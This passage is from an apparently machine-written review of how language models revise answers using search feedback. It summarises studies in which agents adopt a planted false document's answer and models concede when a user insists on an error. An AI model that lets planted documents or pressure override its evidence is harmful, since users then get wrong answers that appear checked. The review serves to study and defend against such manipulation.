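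| Qwen3, 32 billion | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The strongest models nearly solve these tasks, so trouble acting on exact feedback of this kind is no longer a general weakness of language models. Many small and mid-range models still have this trouble, and people often choose such models to check large amounts of text cheaply. Size doesn't reliably predict how well these models do, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 2024 beat a Qwen model four times as large by almost 20 points.

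When Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama met the length target in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%, so better first drafts don't explain Llama's lead. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged, whether the program's feedback was to cut ten words or add twenty.

Most failed attempts went in circles. Between 79% and 90% of them, depending on the task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Among drafts that still broke the rules after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later. This supports CRITIC's rule of stopping when an answer stays the same for two corrections in a row, since little seems to be lost by giving up at that point. (Repetition may just be a sign of a hard case, rather than the cause of the failure.)

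One remedy is to delete the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model sees only its current draft and what is wrong with it. CRITIC already works this way. For two models stuck on exact-length tasks, deleting the history raised the chance that they would stop repeating themselves on the next try by 42 and 49 points, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, it sometimes made them less likely to stop.

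These results apply only partly to feedback about facts. A word count can be trusted, but a search result may contradict what the model learned in training, and its source may be wrong, so the model has to assess the feedback before following it.

### Keeping the old answer in view

CRITIC keeps the old answer in the prompt during revision. If that answer is wrong, its presence could make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) measured this effect directly.

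Four open models first answered difficult research questions from memory. Each model then retried the questions it had got wrong, this time with passages from documents that contained the right answer. In one version, the conversation also included the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently ("The answer is ..."). In another, the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The passages were the same in every version, so the difference in accuracy came from the earlier wrong answer.

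| Model | Accuracy with passages only (%) | Change with confident earlier answer | Change when the user insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

For three of the four models, the earlier answer made almost no difference. Nemotron lost 16.1 points, mostly because it repeated its earlier mistake even when given the right answer. It did so in 27.5% of cases when the earlier answer was stated flatly, but in only 7.5% when that answer began with "My best guess is" and expressed doubt. CRITIC's first answers usually include step-by-step reasoning and a firm conclusion, so they resemble the confident version.

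CRITIC's prompt, however, asks what the problem with the answer is, which pushes the model toward changing it. Pagadala and colleagues didn't ask Nemotron this, so their figures don't show how often it would keep its answer under CRITIC.

A system could use the old answer to write the search queries, then remove it before the model writes a new one. That would have helped Nemotron here, but every old answer in this test was wrong. In real use many are right, and a model may be more likely to keep a right answer if it can still see it. In a separate experiment with search, a tentative hint with the right answer raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron. Whether to remove the old answer, like whether to revise at all, therefore depends on how often it is right.

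### Getting the evidence into the prompt

Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves, on 25 and 26 questions respectively. Each search listed five pages with short previews, and the model chose which to open. When the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first list, the models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. In a related test, listing 20 pages instead of five brought more of the right documents into the results but barely changed accuracy.

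Putting a passage that answered the question in the prompt worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 (95% interval 35 to 66) and 22.4 points for Nemotron (8 to 40), compared with a passage on the same subject that didn't settle the question. The intervals are wide because there were so few questions, but both are entirely above zero.

CRITIC's program always adds a short extract from the top search result to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to open the page itself. However, the extract may leave out the sentence that would show whether the answer is correct.

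Nemotron gained less than Qwen3.5 partly because it often didn't stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its prompt, it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. A limit on searches, like CRITIC's, prevents endless searching but doesn't ensure an answer. An evaluation has to count these empty responses separately from wrong ones because the model already had the evidence it needed, so the remedy is different.

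### Training models to check and revise

FacTool and CRITIC rely on prompts, whose effect ends with the conversation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which builds the habit of correction into the model by rewarding successful attempts.

In their toxicity experiment, Gou and colleagues also list results for a separate corrector that earlier researchers had trained on pairs of more and less toxic texts, rated by Perspective API. It lowered the probability that GPT-2, an old model, would produce a toxic output from 0.520 to 0.026. CRITIC achieved a smaller reduction without training, but in both cases the API supplied both the signal and the final score.

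Training by imitation needs a lot of data. Kamoi and colleagues found that many such methods used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, often written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model on the outcomes of its own revisions. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which reviews this work, attributes usable self-correction to reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

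Whether a model acts on feedback also depends on its training. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher model commented on its attempts. The table shows scores when the model could again talk to a teacher.

| Task | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations with feedback |
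|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Training the model to give better single answers did not improve its use of feedback, while practice with feedback produced gains of 3 to 14 points. This suggests that the resistance to feedback in the earlier experiments comes at least partly from training. But the feedback came from another model, so the result doesn't show that the same training would improve revision based on search results or error messages.

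Studies of simpler feedback have conflicting results. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports over 8% better peak performance when training over five attempts included explicit feedback prompts. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found little benefit in experiments that included GSM8K. A prompt to try again contains no information about what went wrong, so its value may depend heavily on the model and the task.

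Tools can also be used during training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes methods that run a model's programs against tests and turn the results into rewards. This helps the model write better programs on the first attempt, not only repair bad ones afterwards. For search, the method most similar to CRITIC is *ReSeek* (2025), which trains a search agent with a special action for judging its progress, so that it can correct course mid-search. Many earlier search agents learned only from whether the final answer was right, which gave them little guidance about which step had failed.

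Training a model to follow feedback more readily risks making it easier to mislead. A model that has learned to accept every correction would do well in all the experiments above where the feedback was right, but it would be the easiest to mislead where the feedback was wrong. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) warns that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and will probably need filtering.

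## When the evidence is missing, contradictory or false

In most of the experiments on feedback, the model received correct information. But a search engine can return pages that are old, off-topic or false, and both FacTool and CRITIC use whatever it returns.

### Five kinds of faulty evidence

Evidence can be missing because nobody has published any. When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a news report about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, it described one near Worcester that morning. Nobody writes a web page to deny an event that a model has just made up, so a search is unlikely to find anything that refutes it. Yao and colleagues conclude that an approach like CRITIC's doesn't apply to generated news stories. This conclusion fits invented events like the eruption, but it is too broad, since search results nearly doubled the share of false claims that GPT-4o identified in their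 own test.

Evidence can also exist without reaching the model. CRITIC never found the number of track and field titles Americans won at the 1904 Olympics, although it is on record. The last of its five searches returned an Encyclopedia Britannica article about those Games, which may well have included the number, but the extract in Gou and colleagues' listing doesn't.

Evidence can be false because it is outdated. FacTool collected six snippets for the claim that Argentina hasn't won the World Cup since 1986. One said that Argentina last won in 1986 and another listed only two titles, and both were presumably right when written.

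Sometimes the evidence is true but answers a slightly different question. For the question about the Tennessee Volunteers' conference, CRITIC's first search returned a page placing the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, and CRITIC later wrongly changed its answer from Birmingham to Knoxville. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazy Grounding* that true documents about a slightly different question can lead search agents to answer that question instead.

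Contradictory evidence is hard to define. Chern and colleagues give the example of a claim that Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre, for which one snippet gave 1.326 and the other 1.33. GPT-4 labelled the claim false, although it wrote that the difference was minimal and could be due to rounding. The snippets hardly contradict each other, because 1.326 rounds to 1.33. The snippets that put obesity in Ireland at 23% and 18% did disagree. One survey might have been older or used a different method, but the snippets didn't contain enough information to tell.

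False evidence was never true. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test built around misleading documents, includes a trade publication's review of suppliers to a factory. The review names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time, and the factory's records refute this. (The companies, the review and the records are all invented.)

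A model can detect an empty result or two numbers that disagree. It can identify an old page if the page has a date, and an answer to a similar but different question if it rereads the original question. But a well-written false page looks like any other source, so the model needs a second source or its own knowledge to detect the problem.

### One false page in each system

Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system is the least dense. The model correctly answers Saturn, but a prominent web page wrongly names Uranus.

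FacTool would extract the claim "Saturn is the least dense planet in the solar system" and search with two queries, perhaps "Which planet is the least dense?" and "Saturn density". Because it collects snippets from several results, a correct snippet might appear beside the false one, and the verdict would depend on which one the model relied on. If it relied on the false one, FacTool would label the claim false and propose Uranus as a correction, but the response would still name Saturn. A reader would see a false alarm and could dismiss it after checking the snippets.

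CRITIC reads only the top page for each query. It would search for the question, find the false page and write a critique naming Uranus. Its next search, for the proposed answer, might still find a correct page and lead the model to keep Saturn. If it didn't, the model would change the answer to Uranus. In the next round, the search for the question would return the same page. The search for the new answer would be something like "Uranus is the least dense planet in the solar system", which repeats the false page's wording, so that page would probably rank high again. The model would then accept the answer and the loop would end. The user would get a wrong answer that had apparently passed a check, with no sign that the model had first given the right one.

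Leaving the text alone, as FacTool does, is no advantage if the model's first answer is already Uranus. CRITIC would find support for that answer and keep it, and FacTool would label the false claim true. FacTool arguably does more harm in that case, because the "true" label gives the reader a reason not to look further.

### Several results from one source

Searching again helps protect against a false page only if the new result has a different origin. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their writers worked independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 10%.

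The evidence about Argentina is a small example of this. Three of the six snippets included the 2022 title and two were outdated, so a simple count favours the right conclusion by three to two. But two of the three up-to-date snippets begin with the same sentence, and without the duplicate the count is two to two. GPT-4 reached the right conclusion, citing "multiple pieces of evidence" for the 2022 win, but the number of snippets was a poor reason. A better reason is that a page written before the win can't mention it, so the pages that do must be newer.

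CRITIC's searches overlap in a similar way. The five searches about the 1904 Olympics returned only three different pages, because two Wikipedia articles each came up twice, one of them with the same extract both times. In the question comparing the musical acts Badly Drawn Boy and Wolf Alice, the first search led to a collection of sentences on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning data and models. Those sentences had probably been copied from somewhere else, and the model had no way to identify the original source.

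Language models may make this worse. Yao and colleagues mention "news" farms that publish generated reports for advertising revenue. If a model generates a false claim and one of these sites has already published the same claim from a similar model, the search result looks like independent confirmation, although both texts may come from the same mistake in training data.

### Tools that fail without an error message

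In a table comparing CRITIC with other methods, Gou and colleagues rate the reliability of its feedback as "High" and that of feedback from a model alone as "Medium". They give no measurement to support the "High" rating, which is reasonable for an interpreter doing arithmetic but generous for the top result of a web search. They acknowledge that tools can introduce their own biases. However, when they sorted CRITIC's failures on HotpotQA, they attributed the remaining hallucinations to searches that found nothing useful and to evidence the model misread, and had no separate category for pages that were wrong.

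Chern and colleagues likewise trace FacTool's errors on factual claims to bad reasoning, conflicting evidence and ambiguous claims. Neither paper includes an experiment with errors planted in a tool's output, so their results don't show how either system behaves when a tool presents false information as certain.

Some failures are easy to handle because the tool reports them, as the interpreter does when a program crashes. A failed search is harder to spot because it usually still returns normal-looking results. In the Olympics case, the model asked for results from olympic.org and got a Wikipedia article. The same happened with the Hertfordshire fire chief, when the model asked for the county council's website. Both queries had a space after "site:", which probably stopped Google from applying the restriction. Each time, the model noted that the evidence lacked the answer but not that it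 came from the wrong site, so it never retrieved an official page that might have settled the question.

A weak search tool can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when no false documents are involved. *DRNOISE* replaced a search engine that matches documents by meaning with one that matches keywords, keeping the same documents and the same model, GPT-5.4. Correct answers fell from 81 to 23 out of 100. Keyword search still returns a list of results, with little to indicate that better ones exist.

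A faultless tool can also pass on someone else's mistake, as when FacTool's interpreter correctly ran the faulty programs that served as its standard.

### A test with planted documents

The main experiment in *DRNOISE* measures what happens when a false document is available to an agent, a model that decides what to search for and when to stop. The researchers wrote 100 tasks, each with a single right answer that no document states directly, so the agent has to combine records to find it.

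In the supplier task, a directory links supplier codes to names, and other documents list when each certificate expires and when each shipment was due and arrived. Together, these documents show that the right answer is Brindle Components. A second set of records, from the accounts department and the factory gate, also leads to that answer. The ten types of task include finding a date, ranking candidates and adding up costs.

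Each agent attempted every task under two conditions. In one, it could search the records and a large background collection of web documents. The other was the same, except that the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright, such as the review naming Orison Fabrication. In both, the agent could search up to 100 times and got five results per search. The table gives averages over three runs.

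| Model | Correct without the false document (%) | Correct with it (%) | Switched to the planted answer, of tasks solved without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

A single document lowered the scores of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 points. The last column shows that, on most of the tasks they could solve, these models gave exactly the answer that the researchers had planted. Qwen lost the fewest points only because its score was so low to begin with.

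Accuracy on the original tasks did not predict resistance well. MiMo and GPT-5.4 started with similar accuracy, but MiMo ended with almost no tasks right and GPT-5.4 with about one in six. Accuracy also fell from 70% to 22% with MiroFlow, a different research agent that ran on GPT-5.4, so the agent's software wasn't the main cause of the drop.

### Where the agents went wrong

The researchers closely examined one of GPT-5.4's runs, in which correct answers fell from 81 to 12. With the false document present, the agent found it and at least one truthful record in all 100 tasks. But it made 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete set of records for 16 tasks instead of 45.

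When there was no false document, the agent got 81 tasks right but had a complete set for only 45, so it solved at least 36 without one. It may have combined parts of both sets or guessed well. Giving up too early therefore doesn't seem to fully explain its errors, since incomplete records were often enough until a false document offered a ready-made answer.

Three searches that the researchers traced in detail show different failures:

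- In a task about the code name of an experiment, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had any record that could settle the question.
- In a task about company branches, the right branch had to have its battery storage online in June. The agent found a record listing the planted branch's battery as under maintenance, and chose that branch anyway.
- In another supplier task, it found a shipment that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06, which ruled out the planted answer. It also had enough records to identify the right supplier. It searched nine times, four more than it had needed without the false document, and still gave the planted answer.

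The last case shows that early stopping isn't the full explanation. The researchers chose these three cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each failure is.

A simple model in the paper explains why a false answer can win even if the agent is good at using records. Suppose that finding the truth takes m more steps, and that before each one the agent stops with probability s and accepts the answer it has already seen. It then gives the false answer with probability

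1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 25% and the truth is one step away, the agent gives the false answer 25% of the time. If the truth is four steps away, it does so 68% of the time. A larger search allowance doesn't help, because the agent stops long before using up the one it has. The formula assumes that every further search makes progress and that the agent always answers correctly once it has finished, but GPT-5.4 fell short of this. The formula explains how the problem can arise, but the researchers didn't estimate s or m from their data.

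GPT-5.4 could do the reasoning. When the researchers put all the relevant records into its prompt, it solved all 100 tasks, and it solved 91 when they added the false document. In the run with searches, it had switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks. Since it missed only nine with both the records and the false document in its prompt, it must have been able to solve at least 59 of those 68.

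### How far the result carries over

These figures are weak evidence of how often a false page misleads an agent on the open web. The test presents the false answer directly and the true answer indirectly, which gives the false one a large advantage. On the open web, many pages plainly state facts such as the density of Saturn or the winner of a World Cup, and a false page has to compete with them.

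To measure how much this matters, the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer. With the false document still present, GPT-5.4 then solved 63 tasks instead of 12, but it still gave the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

The collection was also closed, and the agent found the false document in every task. On the web, a new page might never rank high enough for anyone to find it. Or it might rank first, if someone wrote it to do so, and other sites might copy it.

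FacTool and CRITIC also differ from these agents by starting with a draft answer. Sometimes the draft would come from the model's memory and might make the model doubt a false page, but memory can't help with invented suppliers. This suggests the result is most relevant to claims about small companies, local events and other subjects that few people write about, where the model knows little and direct statements of the truth are rare. It is less relevant to the general-knowledge questions that Gou and colleagues used.

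### Memory or evidence?

A model that accepts whatever its tools return will repeat their errors. But the tools are there to correct errors in the model's memory, which they can't do if the model relies on its memory whenever the two disagree.

Yao and colleagues' test of GPT-4o with and without search results shows both sides of this.

| GPT-4o's verdicts | True claims, memory | True claims, search | False claims, memory | False claims, search |
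|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Searching improved the results on false claims, but at least 31 true claims no longer got the right verdict. GPT-4o also accepted more than twice as many false claims as before, although the procedure is meant to catch them. Verdicts counted as right even if the reasoning was faulty.

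A short calculation shows when it pays to side with the evidence. Suppose that memory gives the right verdict on a share a of claims, that the evidence points to the right verdict on a share b, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the evidence is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

If a model's memory is right 60% of the time and the evidence 90%, the evidence is right in 86% of their disagreements. If memory is right 95% of the time, the same evidence is right in only 32%. The break-even point is where the two are equally reliable. As with revising answers, a tool that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

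A single rule for all claims would be a mistake, because no model is equally reliable on everything. Working from memory, GPT-4o failed to give a correct, properly reasoned verdict on 39% of claims in national or international stories and 80% of claims in local ones. Yao and colleagues also found more errors on claims about events than on claims about stable facts, such as someone's nationality. A checker could reasonably rely on a search over its memory for who currently runs a fire service, but require much stronger evidence before changing its answer about where a well-known sports conference has its headquarters.

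Models don't reliably make this distinction on their own. GPT-5.4 followed a false document instead of the records. In the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, Nemotron often repeated its own wrong answer even when given the right passage. An instruction to trust sources more would probably help Nemotron but make GPT-5.4's problem worse.

### Remedies and what they cost

The researchers behind *DRNOISE* tried several changes with GPT-5.4. The false document was present every time.

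| Change | Correct (of 100) | Planted answer, of the 81 tasks solved without the false document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 68 |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 56 |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 16 |
| Instruction to cite two independent records | 64 | 17 |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 44 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 67 |

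The general instruction to verify told the agent to make sure that its documents supported the answer and to keep searching for confirmation. It is easy to add and requires only some extra searching. It helped only a little, as one would expect, since the planted document does support the planted answer.

The more specific instructions worked far better. They warned the agent that a summary might state an answer directly, and told it to follow the records if the two conflicted. The researchers call these prompts attack-aware and don't present them as a general defence. Whoever writes them has to know in advance what kind of document will be wrong, and in these tasks the records were always right. On the web, an official summary may correct an error in an early record, and an agent following the same instruction would then choose the error.

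GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim less often when it came from an anonymous forum post, but still did so on more than half of the tasks it could solve. An official-looking audit report was no more persuasive than the trade review. Judging a page by its appearance therefore gives some protection against careless falsehoods but little against good imitations of reliable sources. It also excludes true information, because a forum may be the only place that describes a software fault or a local event.

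FacTool would need a change before it could use this remedy. In the cases Chern and colleagues print, the model receives snippets without the name or address of the source site, and mostly without dates. CRITIC's listings do include page titles. Passing on the site and date would take only a few more tokens per snippet and would also help with outdated evidence.

Telling the agent to cite two independent records worked no better than telling it to check summaries against records, since the difference of three tasks could easily be chance. Corroboration may still be useful, because the agent already had to combine several records to answer. But the result suggests that requiring a second source adds little once the agent is looking at the right kind of source.

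Checking that two sources are independent takes more work than finding them, because it means comparing their wording, dates and references to see whether one copied the other. FacTool already needs more than nine searches for an average response, and requiring a second, independent source for each claim could easily double that. It would also leave many true claims unconfirmed, because only one page mentions them.

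Tracing to original records was the most effective remedy in the table, but it takes a lot of work. The 100 tasks involve 1,650 records, divided into two sets per task of about eight documents each, whereas FacTool makes two queries per claim. Supplying every record in the prompt worked even better, but this requires someone to know already which documents matter. For many everyday claims, the original records are private or don't exist.

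A checker can abstain when the evidence is poor. CRITIC can refuse to answer, but FacTool has no label for abstaining. In Yao and colleagues' data, the search returned nothing for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were right. Requiring evidence for every verdict would have prevented the 10 wrong verdicts but also lost the 64 right ones.

Yao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o guessed a claim was false when the search returned no results. The test favored this guess because 76% of its claims were false. If only 5% of the claims in an ordinary response were false, most of the claims rejected this way would be true statements that are hard to look up.

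Abstaining helps only on cases a model would otherwise get wrong, so abstaining more often doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judge the 47 complete news stories that GPT-4o had written, all of which contained errors. GPT-4o declined to judge 2 of them and GPT-4 Turbo declined 10. Yet GPT-4 Turbo made 8 wrong judgements to GPT-4o's 9, and 7 fewer right ones. The two models did equally well on the stories written by GLM-4.

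Yao and colleagues recommend human review when a search finds no evidence. A person can phone the fire service, recognise a copied article or ask for the original document, and neither FacTool nor CRITIC can do any of these. Human review takes time, but limiting it to claims without a verdict would miss errors. With search results, GPT-4o left 112 of the 697 claims without a verdict and judged another 92 wrongly.

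A person could instead review every claim the checker rejects. At FacTool's 2023 error rates, with 5% of claims false, the reviewer would have to read about 180 flagged claims per 1,000 to find 40 real errors, which would take six hours at two minutes per claim. The reviewer would still miss false claims that FacTool accepted because of a false page, so they should also check some of the accepted claims, starting with those that rest on a single source. To review CRITIC's output this way, the reviewer also needs to see the first answer and the page that changed it, because the final answer doesn't show that the model first gave a different one.
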